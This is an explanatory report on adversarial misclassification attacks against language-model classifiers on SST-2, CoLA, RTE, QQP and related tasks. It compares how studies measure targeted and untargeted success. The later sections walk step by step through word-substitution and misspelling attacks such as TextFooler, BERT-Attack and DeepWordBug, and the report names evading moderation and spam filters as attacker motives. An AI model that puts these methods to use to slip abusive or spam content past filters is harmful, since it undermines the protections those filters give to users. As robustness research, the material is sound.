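# Targeted misclassification attacks on language-model classifiers: sentiment, grammaticality, entailment and paraphrase

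## The benchmarks and how a language model assigns a label

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Many classifiers today are language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. A misclassification attack is a small, deliberate change to the text that makes such a model give a wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. Researchers call the model under attack the victim model. They usually use public datasets to measure attacks. People have already labelled every text in these datasets, so anyone can check whether the model was right before the change and wrong after it.

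### The tasks

Four English datasets recur in this research: SST-2, CoLA, RTE and QQP. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined them with five others in a suite called the General Language Understanding Evaluation.

The task in SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, is to label a piece of a film review as positive or negative. One training example, from the data card on the hosting site Hugging Face, is "hide new secretions from the parental units", labeled "negative". Like most of the training set, it is a phrase cut from a full sentence. Potts, a co-author of the original treebank, counts 3,610 positive and 3,310 negative full sentences in its training portion, about a tenth of the 67,349 items that GLUE supplies.

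CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, tests whether a model can tell acceptable English sentences, such as "They can sing.", from unacceptable ones, such as "many evidence was provided." Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, took 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics publications and mostly kept the linguists' own verdicts as labels. Linguists build their bad examples to differ from good ones in a single respect, so an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one can differ by one word. Some of the labels are also disputable. When five linguistics PhD students judged 200 of the sentences, their majority verdict contradicted the label on 13% of them.

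In RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), each input is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first. An example in the data card pairs "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." with "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." and labels the pair "not entailment". The second sentence contradicts the first, but a pair in which the first sentence left the matter open would get the same label, because GLUE merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one class.

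QQP (Quora Question Pairs) contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled by whether they mean the same thing. For example, "How is the life of a math student?" is paired with a question about preparing for a Japanese-language exam, and the pair is labeled "not duplicate".

This report also covers two datasets that some studies used instead. MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, applies QQP's task to pairs of news sentences and has a hundredth of the training data. MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference Corpus, has separate labels for "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", so an attacker can choose between two wrong labels. Such substitutions are common. In *DA³*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested the attack of that name on SST-2, CoLA, RTE and MRPC but not QQP. AdvGLUE, a ready-made collection of attacked GLUE inputs, includes SST-2, QQP, MNLI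 and RTE but not CoLA or MRPC. Each AdvGLUE set has only 78 to 162 validation items, according to TensorFlow's catalogue.

The sizes in the table below come from the Hugging Face card, and the metrics from the GLUE paper. Di Liello (2023) computed the label shares in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers*.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Classes | Label shares in the training set | Official metric |
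|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 2 | negative 44.2%, positive 55.8% | accuracy |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 2 | unacceptable 29.5%, acceptable 70.5% | Matthews correlation |
| RTE | 2,490 | 2 | entailment 50.2%, not entailment 49.8% | accuracy |
| QQP | 363,846 | 2 | not duplicate 63.1%, duplicate 36.9% | accuracy and F1 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 2 | not equivalent 32.6%, equivalent 67.4% | accuracy and F1 |
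| MNLI | 392,702 | 3 | entailment 33.3%, neutral 33.3%, contradiction 33.4% | accuracy, on matched and mismatched sources |

GLUE's test labels are not public, so attack studies generally use the validation sets. RTE's validation set has only 277 pairs, so one pair changes accuracy by more than a third of a percentage point. SST-2's has 872 items, CoLA's has 1,043, and QQP's has 40,430.

### Accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation

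Accuracy is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly. Accuracy on unaltered inputs is called clean accuracy and is the baseline for measuring any attack. Accuracy misleads when one class is much larger than the other, and CoLA is the standard example.

About 721 of CoLA's 1,043 validation sentences are acceptable, so a program that ignores its input and always answers "acceptable" is right 69.1% of the time.

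F1 does not help here, although it was meant for imbalanced data. It treats one class as "positive" and takes the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of truly positive inputs that the model finds. This equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. If "acceptable" is the positive class, the program that always gives that answer has 721 true positives, 322 false positives and no false negatives. Its F1 is 0.82, even higher than its accuracy. F1 is useful on QQP because the positive class, "duplicate", is the smaller one. A program that always answers "not duplicate" gets 63% accuracy but an F1 of zero.

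Matthews correlation uses all four cells of the table of right and wrong answers, including the true negatives (TN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and answers unrelated to the true labels score 0 on average, whatever the class balance. A program that always answers "acceptable" has no true negatives and no false negatives, so both products in the numerator are zero. The denominator is also zero, and by convention the score is then 0. A model that caught half of the 322 unacceptable sentences but wrongly rejected 80 acceptable ones would have an accuracy of 76.9%, just under eight points higher than the constant answer, and a Matthews correlation of 0.43.

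*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports the score from always giving the most common label, using each task's own metric: 0.00 on CoLA, 0.51 on SST-2, 0.53 on RTE and 0.75 on MRPC. The MRPC score is so high because it averages accuracy and F1.

Attack papers often report plain accuracy for every task, including CoLA, so readers need to compare each figure with the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. The *DA³* experiments started from a model with a clean accuracy of 81.2% on CoLA, 12 points above that baseline, and 92.4% on SST-2, about 41 points above it.

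### Three ways to get a label out of a language model

In the older method, a developer adds a small output layer to a pretrained model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. The model turns the text into a list of numbers, and the new layer combines those numbers into one raw score for each class. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. The developer then fine-tunes the whole model, which means training it further on the task's labelled examples. In the version of BERT that Dodge and colleagues used, the new layer held 2,048 of about 340 million parameters.

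This recipe gives a somewhat different classifier every time. The same team ran it 625 times each on RTE, CoLA and MRPC and 225 times on SST-2, changing only the random starting weights of the new layer and the order of the training examples. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.003 on SST-2, 0.069 on RTE and 0.101 on CoLA, and on the three smaller datasets some runs scored about the same as always giving one label. An attack on one fine-tuned RTE model therefore tests only one of the widely varying classifiers that the recipe can produce.

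A model can also classify without a new layer. The user writes a prompt that contains the text, a question about it and a cue such as "Answer:". The model computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next, and the user compares only the probabilities of the label words, which stand for the classes. Suppose "positive" gets 0.30, "negative" gets 0.12, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.58. The label is "positive", and rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one gives 0.71 for "positive" and 0.29 for "negative".

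Finally, the model can write its answer as text, which a second program parses into a label. Some models learn to do this in training. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) trains a model to answer inputs that begin "cola sentence:" with the word "acceptable" or "unacceptable". A general chat model can instead be told in the prompt how to answer. For SST-2, Wang and colleagues in *DA³* told Meta's Llama 2 to answer "positive" or "negative", in lowercase and in one word. A model may still refuse or write something else, so the parser needs a rule for answers that match no label.

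The label-word comparison and the written answer don't always agree. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the option in the written answer 51.4% of the time, and accuracy was 34.9% by probability and 41.0% by text. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a larger accuracy gap for Google's Gemma 7B, 30.2% by probability and 50.8% by text, and almost none for Mistral 7B. These results come from small models from 2023 and early 2024, and the two methods tended to agree more often in larger models. The results may also differ for sentiment labels, since the tests used four-option exam questions. Still, an edit that reverses the order of two label-word probabilities may not change what the model writes, so an attack result is hard to interpret without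 knowing which of the two the researchers used.

Prompting can also produce a victim model with low accuracy. In the *DA³* experiments, Llama 2 7B had a clean accuracy, averaged over five prompts, of 89.9% on SST-2 but only 71.0% on CoLA, 57.8% on RTE and 67.9% on MRPC. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 69.1%, 52.7% and 68.4% on those three. When a model barely beats that baseline, changing its answer shows little about how robustly it can do the task. Mistral 7B reached about 80% on all three with the same method, so prompting itself was not the problem.

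### The margin

Whichever method produces the scores, the margin is the predicted label's score minus the runner-up's. Suppose a fine-tuned SST-2 model gives a review a raw score of 2.1 for "positive" and −0.4 for "negative". The margin is 2.5. After softmax, the probabilities are 0.924 and 0.076, a margin of 0.848. An attacker then swaps one word, and the raw scores become 0.8 and 1.0. The label changes to "negative", with a probability of only 0.55.

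Successful attacks often change the label by only a small margin. *DA³* reports the probability of the winning label before and after BERT-Attack, a 2020 method that replaces words one by one. On SST-2 and MRPC, most original texts had a winning probability above 0.9, which for two classes is a margin above 0.8. Most of the altered MRPC texts were below 0.6, a margin under 0.2, probably because the search stops at the first edit that changes the label. The small margin also makes altered texts easier to detect, since a defender can flag every input on which the model is unusually unsure.

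### Adversarial examples and what the attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model mislabel it, while a careful reader would still give it the original label. In an example from *DA³*, a BERT model labels a line of a review ending "you've lost weight!" as negative, but labels it positive when "lost" is replaced with "corrected".

The definition sets two conditions. A program can check that the model's label changed, but a person has to judge whether the old label is still correct, and the formal problem statement in *DA³* omits this condition. The difficulty is worse in text than in images because text is discrete, a property that Belinkov and Glass (2018) also point out in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, but the smallest possible edit to a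 text is a whole character, which a reader may well notice.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small shift in the numbers representing each word would change a label's score. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the output. If the output includes probabilities, the attacker can tell whether an edit has narrowed the margin even when the label stays the same, but if it is only the label, most failed attempts look alike. An attacker who cannot query the model under attack at all can still build adversarial examples on another model and hope that they transfer.

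The terms describe the access an attack uses, so researchers can treat a public model as a black box. *DA³* used full access to attack fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models. It then tested the texts made by attacking BERT on Llama 2, which it treated as a black box even though anyone can download the model's weights.

Outside research, attackers usually want to change a label in one particular direction. A spammer wants spam labeled as ordinary mail, not the reverse. Someone who posts abuse wants a moderation filter to label it harmless. A seller might want bad reviews to count as good ones in an automatic summary, and a competitor might want the opposite. Paraphrase and entailment tasks have rough counterparts. A spammer could reword a question just enough for a duplicate filter to miss it, or phrase a false claim so that a fact-checking system treats the evidence as supporting it. A motive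 is harder to find for CoLA, beyond getting bad prose past an automatic grader. Studies include it more because it is part of GLUE than because of any known attacker.

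## What counts as a targeted or an untargeted success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Published success rates are often hard to compare because studies use different denominators and many do not report which wrong label the model gave.

### The rates and their denominators

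Let N be the number of test inputs. For each input, y is the correct label, f(x) is the victim model's label for the original text x, and f(x′) is its label for the altered text x′. If the attack returns no altered text for an input, x′ is the same as x.

Clean accuracy = (inputs with f(x) = y) / N

Untargeted success rate = (inputs with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y) / (inputs with f(x) = y)

Targeted success rate, for a target label t = (inputs with f(x) = y, y ≠ t and f(x′) = t) / (inputs with f(x) = y and y ≠ t)

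Directional success rate from a to b = (inputs with f(x) = y = a and f(x′) = b) / (inputs with f(x) = y = a)

After-attack accuracy = (inputs with f(x′) = y) / N

The three success rates leave out inputs that the model got wrong from the start, because the attacker has nothing to gain there. After-attack accuracy keeps them in the denominator. If the attack leaves those inputs alone, a simple rule connects the measures:

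After-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − untargeted success rate)

*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the open-source attack library TextAttack, gives an example with 200 film reviews. The model mislabelled 43 of them before any edit. The attack ran on the other 157 and flipped 128, a success rate of 81.5%. The model still labelled 29 reviews correctly, so its after-attack accuracy was 29/200, or 14.5%. Multiplying the original accuracy by the attack's failure rate gives the same figure, 78.5% × (1 − 0.815). Dividing the 128 flips by all 200 reviews would instead give a success rate of 64%.

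Some papers count an attack as successful when it changes the model's original answer, f(x′) ≠ f(x), rather than when the new answer is wrong. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) does this for its untargeted attack. The two definitions agree on every input the model originally classified correctly. If the model misclassified the original input, the changed answer may be correct, and it must be correct when there are only two labels.

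The numerator also depends on which edits a study allows. TextAttack advises against directly comparing the success rates of its ready-made attacks, because each sets its own limits on how much of the text may change. A higher rate may come from looser limits rather than a better search. None of the formulas accounts for whether a reader would still give the altered text its original label.

Directional rates can differ widely within one experiment. If a model correctly labels 90 positive and 95 negative reviews, and an attack flips 54 of the positive and 19 of the negative ones, the success rate is 60% from positive to negative and 20% from negative to positive.

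- From positive to negative, the success rate is 54/90, or 60%.
- From negative to positive, it is 19/95, or 20%.
- Overall, it is 73/185, or 39.5%.

A seller who wants bad reviews classified as good should expect the 20% success rate, and a competitor who wants good reviews classified as bad should expect the 60%. The overall rate applies to neither attacker, and it depends on the mix of reviews in the test set. With 45 correctly labelled positive reviews and 140 negative ones, the same two rates would give 27 + 28 = 55 flips out of 185, or 29.7%. The reported success rate would be almost ten points lower with the same attack and model.

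### Two labels, three labels and answers that match no label

When there are only two labels, a targeted and an untargeted attack on a single input are the same thing, because only one label is wrong. If the correct label is "positive", both attacks succeed when the classifier outputs "negative".

The search is usually the same too. TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* describes an untargeted goal that lowers the correct label's score until the model no longer predicts that label, and a targeted goal that raises the target label's score. In a classifier with two labels whose probabilities sum to one, an edit that lowers "positive" from 0.9 to 0.7 must raise "negative" from 0.1 to 0.3, so both goals rank every candidate edit in the same order.

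SST-2, CoLA, RTE and QQP each have two labels, so an untargeted attack on any of them is also a targeted attack on each input, with the opposite label as the target. Studies that report untargeted attacks on these datasets often don't give a separate success rate for each direction of label change. This matters because most attack software is designed for untargeted success. Of the 15 attacks on classifiers that TextAttack lists with an ordinary classification goal, 13 are untargeted only, including the widely used TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

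Prompted models complicate this slightly, because the probabilities of the label words do not sum to one. Suppose the correct label, "positive", has a probability of 0.30 and the target, "negative", has 0.12. One edit lowers "positive" to 0.15 and leaves "negative" unchanged. Another lowers "positive" only to 0.25 but raises "negative" to 0.20. A search that minimizes the probability of the correct label word would choose the first edit, while one that maximizes the probability of the target word would choose the second. The two searches may therefore end with different texts, although the test for whether a given text has flipped the label is the same for both.

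A model that writes its answer can also give one that matches no label, such as a refusal or "mixed". Suppose a model labels 100 positive reviews correctly. After an attack, it answers "positive" for 60, "negative" for 25 and something unusable for 15. The targeted success rate is 25%, and the untargeted rate is 40% because it also counts the 15 unusable answers. An attack that mostly makes a model refuse can therefore have a high untargeted rate and be useless to someone who needs the answer "negative". If the researchers drop the unusable answers from the count, both rates become 25/85, or 29.4%.

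With three labels, an attack can succeed as an untargeted attack but fail as a targeted one, even when every answer is valid. For example, a model might give an entailment pair probabilities of 0.60 for "entailment", 0.30 for "neutral" and 0.10 for "contradiction". An edit changes these to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. The model now answers "neutral", so an untargeted attack has succeeded, but one with the target "contradiction" has not.

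*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) measures this gap on SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has the same three labels as MNLI. The paper introduces an attack called HydraText and compares it with four others that also replace words and use only the model's output probabilities. In the targeted tests, the target was "contradiction" for pairs labelled "entailment", "entailment" for pairs labelled "contradiction", and one of those two at random for neutral pairs. All five attacks had lower success rates against BERT in the targeted tests than in the untargeted ones.

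| Attack on BERT, SNLI | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 54.6% | 30.3% |
| GA | 59.8% | 37.4% |
| TextFooler | 88.9% | 56.0% |
| PSO | 91.9% | 72.8% |
| HydraText | 92.2% | 73.9% |

The targeted rate should be lower, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success but not the reverse. The size of the drop is harder to predict. TextFooler was three points behind PSO without a target but 17 points behind with one, so an untargeted rate is a poor guide to how well an attack can reach a chosen label. Targets also raised the average number of queries to the model, from 69 to 120 for TextFooler and from 141 to 446 for PSO.

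The rule for choosing targets probably made the task harder than average. No pair had "neutral" as its target, and an edit that breaks an entailment may often make the pair neutral rather than contradictory.

All the attacks in the table are black-box, meaning they don't use the model's parameters. Belinkov and Glass's 2018 survey, now dated on this point, said that targeted attacks typically needed access to those parameters, and suggested this as a reason why most attacks on text were untargeted. The HydraText experiments also included versions that received only the predicted label, without probabilities. In that setting, HydraText reached 82.6% targeted success against BERT, but it needed an average of 2,681 queries per input, compared with 481 for the untargeted version.

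### One target label for every input

Targeted and untargeted success also differ, even with two labels, when the attacker uses the same target for the whole test set. If 37 of 100 question pairs are duplicates, as in QQP, an attack that makes the model answer "duplicate" every time leaves it right on those 37, so after-attack accuracy is 37%, while an attack that always forces "not duplicate" leaves accuracy at 63%.

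Both attacks have complete targeted success: they change the model's answer to the target label on every pair that it had labelled correctly and whose label was not already the target. The 26-point difference in accuracy comes entirely from the class balance, so it does not mean that the model resists one attack better than the other.

The rule that connects after-attack accuracy to clean accuracy does not hold here. Suppose the model correctly classified 33 of the 37 duplicates and 57 of the 63 other pairs before the attack, a clean accuracy of 90%.

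| Forced answer | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Accuracy by the rule | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "duplicate" | 57/57 = 100% | 57/90 = 63.3% | 33% | 37% |
| "not duplicate" | 33/33 = 100% | 33/90 = 36.7% | 57% | 63% |

The actual figures are higher because the forced answer also corrects some of the model's mistakes. In the first row, it corrects four duplicates that the model had labelled "not duplicate", and in the second, six non-duplicates that the model had labelled "duplicate". An attack that searches for a separate edit for each text normally skips inputs the model already gets wrong, but a fixed string added to every text may force the same label on all of them, including those inputs.

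The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of the two attacks. Forcing "duplicate" lowers accuracy more, but forcing "not duplicate" lowers F1 more when "duplicate" is the positive class. Forcing "not duplicate" brings F1 to 0, while forcing "duplicate" leaves it at 2 × 37 / (2 × 37 + 63), or 0.54.

On CoLA, a completely successful attack can barely change accuracy. An attack that made Llama 2 7B, as prompted in the *DA³* experiments, label every sentence acceptable would lower its accuracy only from 71.0% to 69.1%, although its Matthews correlation would fall to 0. Forcing "unacceptable" on every sentence would lower accuracy to 30.9%. On SST-2 and RTE, where the classes are nearly equal in size, forcing either label on every input leaves accuracy near 50%. An attack can reduce a two-label model's accuracy to 0% only if it targets the opposite of each input's correct label.

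Software defaults can hide these differences. TextAttack's targeted goal uses one fixed class for all inputs, class 0 by default. In the usual numbering, class 0 is "negative" on SST-2, "entailment" on RTE and "not duplicate" on QQP, so a default run tests only one direction.

The library's source code also treats the goal as complete if the correct label is already the target, whatever the model predicts. Of the 100 question pairs, 63 would meet the goal "not duplicate" before any edit. Researchers who counted them as successes would report a success rate of at least 63% for an attack that changed no predictions. A stricter version of the goal, which requires the model to predict the target, removes these false successes. But if the model has mislabelled one of the 63, an attack can still "succeed" by making the model answer correctly. Leaving out all inputs whose correct label is the target,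 as the formula for targeted success does, avoids both problems.

### T3 on sentiment and question answering

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *T3*, reported both kinds of success on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, which their models rated from one to five stars. The target was five stars for reviews below three stars and one star for reviews above three. A small error, such as rating a five-star review as four stars, therefore counted as an untargeted success but not a targeted one.

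T3 leaves the review as it is and adds a sentence at the start. It takes a seed sentence, often one from the review itself, and a neural network converts it into a list of numbers. The attack then adjusts those numbers by gradient descent, which needs white-box access, and a second network turns them back into text. For a target label t, the attack minimizes this quantity, along with the size of the change:

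max(highest raw score among the other labels − raw score of t, −κ)

The difference falls below zero when the target label t has the highest score, and the targeted attack has then succeeded. The constant κ sets how much further the search widens t's lead. An untargeted attack could stop as soon as any wrong label scored higher than the correct one. With two labels these conditions are identical, but with five, t must also score higher than the three other wrong labels.

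The table gives the results against BERT. The transfer rows cover texts that were built using another model and then tried on BERT. Seq2Sick is an older gradient-based attack, which the team adapted to classification. T3, Seq2Sick and TextFooler could edit only the added sentence.

| Attack | Access to BERT | Gave the target label | Gave any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | not reported | 29.7% |
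| T3 | white-box | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Seq2Sick | white-box | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| T3 | transfer | 49.9% | 68.6% |
| Seq2Sick | transfer | 21.8% | 51.0% |
| TextFooler | black-box | 4.2% | 31.8% |

With full access to the model, targeted attacks succeeded almost as often as untargeted ones. The gap between the two success rates grew to 19 points for T3 when the attack had to transfer to another model, and to 28 points for TextFooler.

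Part of that gap comes from the denominator. The last column appears to cover all test reviews, not just those that BERT first labelled correctly, because the paper reports BERT's accuracy under the white-box T3 attack as 0.7%, which is exactly 100% minus the 99.3% success rate. BERT's clean accuracy was 70.3%, so it was wrong on 29.7% of reviews without any attack, and TextFooler's 31.8% is only two points higher. Under the formula for untargeted success, TextFooler's rate would be about 3%, assuming it corrected none of BERT's errors. The same correction lowers T3's transfer result from 68.6% to about 55%. The targeted column needs less correction because a model seldom gives five stars to a one-star review without an attack.

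Wang and colleagues also built a version of T3 that keeps the added sentence more grammatical. In a transfer test between two BERT models, with the sentence at the start of the review, this version produced a wrong label 53.2% of the time but the target label only 21.7% of the time. The less constrained version produced a wrong label 87.8% of the time and the target label 82.0% of the time. The stricter limits on the text thus reduced targeted success much more than untargeted success. Human accuracy on the reviews fell from 95% to 82% with either version, so the added sentences may have confused people too, and some of the "wrong" labels may have been defensible.

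Question answering has far more possible wrong answers. The team used SQuAD, a dataset in which the model must answer by picking out part of a passage. One passage says that Jonathan Powell of the BBC suspended a television series in 1989. The attack added the sentence "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the model named Trump as the person who ended the series.

In the experiments, an answer-targeted attack fixed the words of the false answer, such as "Donald Trump". A position-targeted attack fixed only the place in the passage from which the model should take its answer, and the search could change the words there. BERT's answers exactly matched the correct ones 81.2% of the time without an attack, 43.2% under the answer-targeted attack and 29.3% under the position-targeted one. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the attacks to the search having more freedom when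 the words are not fixed.

An attack counted as a targeted success when the model's output exactly matched the attacker's chosen false answer. The rate was 43.4% for BERT and 71.2% for BiDAF, an older model. Universal triggers, which are fixed strings that an attacker adds to any input, reached only 1.4% and 21.2%. BiDAF's targeted rate can exceed its score of 60.0% without the attack because the count includes questions it already answered incorrectly.

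### Aiming by the difference between two classes

Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, tested whether a black-box attacker can steer a model by choosing which words to edit. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a class's probability by removing or altering words and measuring the effect on the output. To move texts from class A to class B, they computed a difference for each word w:

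ΔS(w) = S_A(w) − S_B(w)

S_A and S_B are the word's importance for the two classes. A word with a large positive difference S_A − S_B supports A and does little for B, or counts against B, so the attack edits that word first. An ordinary untargeted attack of this type would rank words only by their importance for the current class.

The team computed average rankings from small separate samples of 100 articles for AG News, an English news dataset, and 40 for a set of Polish Wikipedia articles. Both datasets have four classes. The attack then either replaced high-ranking words with synonyms or randomly deleted letters from them, and discarded any version that a sentence-similarity model scored below 95%.

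In one successful attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, replacing "state" with "commonwealth" in a news item about funding for New York schools changed the label from world news to business. The importance of "state" was 0.021 for world news and −0.019 for business, and this difference of 0.040 was the largest for any word in the text.

The victim models were a fine-tuned BERT, which had a clean accuracy of 95% on AG News, and two prompted models, OpenChat and GPT-4o-mini, which had 85% each. Synonym replacement changed the label to some wrong class for 2.3% of the AG News test articles with BERT, 7.4% with OpenChat and 7.7% with GPT-4o-mini. For class A, Gniewkowski and colleagues also reported which classes the articles were assigned to after the attack. The table compares the targeted attack, which ran once for each target class, with an untargeted attack that happened to produce the same class.

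| Victim model | Attack | A to B | A to C | A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | aimed | 2.28% | 2.34% | 2.40% |
| BERT | unaimed | 0.94% | 0.76% | 0.53% |
| OpenChat | aimed | 2.75% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| OpenChat | unaimed | 3.74% | 2.87% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | aimed | 3.10% | 3.04% | 2.98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | unaimed | 3.16% | 3.22% | 1.17% |

The team concluded that targeted attacks were more effective than untargeted ones. The table supports this for BERT, where targeting roughly tripled the average rate. For the two prompted models, targeting helped only with class D, which the untargeted attack seldom reached. In the other two directions, it made no clear difference for GPT-4o-mini and lowered the rates for OpenChat. OpenChat's average doesn't show these differences, because it is nearly the same with targeting (2.61%) as without (2.65%).

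An untargeted attack gives each article one final label, so the three rates in its row add up to the share of class A articles whose label changed, which is 7.55% for GPT-4o-mini. The targeted rates come from three separate attacks and may count the same article up to three times, so their sum doesn't give that share.

As in *T3*, the denominator differs from the one in the formulas. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of articles out of 1,710, a quarter of the test set, so the team apparently divided by all class A articles, including those the model misclassified before the attack. If GPT-4o-mini classified 85% of them correctly, counting only those would raise its average targeted success rate from 3.0% to about 3.6%.

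On the Polish articles, aimed letter deletion moved 7.4% of class A to the target class with BERT, compared with 0.7% for unaimed deletion. Class A has only about 90 test articles, so the difference is about six articles. With GPT-4o-mini, neither kind of edit moved any class A articles to the target.

### A 93.75% success rate against a model at chance

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, tested TextFooler on 100 SST-2 inputs with BERT-base as the victim model. Accuracy fell from 48% to 3%, and they reported a success rate of 93.75%. The attack ran only on the 48 inputs that BERT first labelled correctly, and it flipped 45 of them. The paper's formula for the published rate divides by those 48 inputs, but the paper also gives a formula that divides by the whole test set, which would yield 45%.

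The starting accuracy is a bigger problem than the choice of denominator. On a task with two nearly equal classes, 48% is about what random guessing would achieve. The fine-tuned BERT in the *DA³* experiments reached 92.4% on SST-2, so this BERT-base had probably not learned the task, perhaps because no one had trained its output layer for it. If so, its 48 correct answers were mostly luck, and the attack did not have to overcome any ability to recognize sentiment.

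When a model's accuracy is at chance, an attack's success rate shows how much the model's answers vary with the wording, which has little to do with how securely it can tell a good review from a bad one. Suppose a model assigns each distinct wording a label by coin toss and always repeats that label for the same wording. Each new wording has a 50% chance of flipping the label, so the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. TextFooler used an average of 48 queries per input. A model that answers "negative" to everything is also right about half the time, but no edit can flip its answer, so the success rate against it is zero.

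The same caution applies to the models that Gidatkar and colleagues describe as resistant. RoBERTa-base, a model closely related to BERT, classified 7 of 20 inputs correctly, and BERT-Attack flipped none of the 7. Gidatkar and colleagues call this complete resilience to the attack, but a model with 35% accuracy may be giving answers that depend little on the text. Seven attempts are also very few. An attack with a true success rate of 35% would still fail on all seven about one time in twenty.

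## Editing words and characters one input at a time

A per-input attack searches for a separate edit for each text. Most such attacks find the words that most affect the model's answer, try replacements for them one at a time, and stop when the label changes. The attacker needs only the model's output probabilities.

### The search step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which many later studies use for comparison. It attacks a text as follows:

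1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. That fall is the word's importance.
2. Sort the words by importance and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most important word, list up to 50 near-synonyms.
4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech, and those that change the sentence too much according to a sentence-similarity model.
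5. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and query the victim model. If any of them flip the label, return the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stop.
6. If none do, keep the candidate that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

Let F_y(x) be the model's probability for the correct label y. The importance of a word w is then

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

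If deleting w changes the predicted label to z, the score also includes the rise in z's probability, F_z(x without w) − F_z(x). With two classes, this doubles the score.

Suppose a model labels the review "a slow story with a wonderful cast" positive with a confidence of 0.93. The figures here are invented. Deleting each content word gives these scores:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
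|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| cast | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| story | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.97 | −0.04 |

The search starts with "wonderful". The candidate replacements are "marvelous", "terrific", "wondrous", "wonderfully" and "unbelievable". The part-of-speech check removes "wonderfully", and the similarity check removes "unbelievable", which would have lowered the confidence to 0.31 and flipped the label. The search queries the model only about candidates that pass the checks. The other three give 0.90, 0.84 and 0.66. None flips the label, so the search keeps "wondrous", which gives the lowest confidence, and moves on to "cast". For that word, "actors" gives 0.61, "ensemble" 0.46 and "troupe" 0.39. The last two flip the label, and "ensemble" keeps the sentence closer to the original, so the attack returns "a slow story with a wondrous ensemble", which the model labels negative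 with a confidence of 0.54.

The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions (including the function words) and six for the candidates. It changed two of the seven words, or 29%.

### Synonyms, predicted words and misspellings

TextFooler finds synonyms with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together. Ordinary vectors also place opposites close together. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* gives the example of "expensive", whose nearest neighbours include "cheaper". TextFooler therefore uses vectors that other researchers adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms, and accepts only words whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. The vectors still ignore context, so the sentence check matters. In "like a south of the border melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was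 on and with "mise" when it was off.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its replacement words from BERT itself, a masked language model trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. The attack scores each word by putting a mask in its place. It then gives a second copy of BERT the whole sentence once, with no words hidden, and takes the most probable words at every position. The original words stay visible because, with "cat" hidden in "I like the cat.", the model could just as well predict "dog".

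The candidates suit the context but can reverse the sentence's meaning, so BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks. It runs no grammar or similarity model during the search and accepts the first candidate that flips the label. In one long film review, changing only "story" to "plot" flipped the label from negative to positive.

DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) presented in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, misspells words instead. It swaps two neighbouring letters, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one, so that "Computer" becomes "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer". Many classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. A typo in "wonderful" therefore turned it into "unknown" in the model's input, while a reader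 could still understand it.

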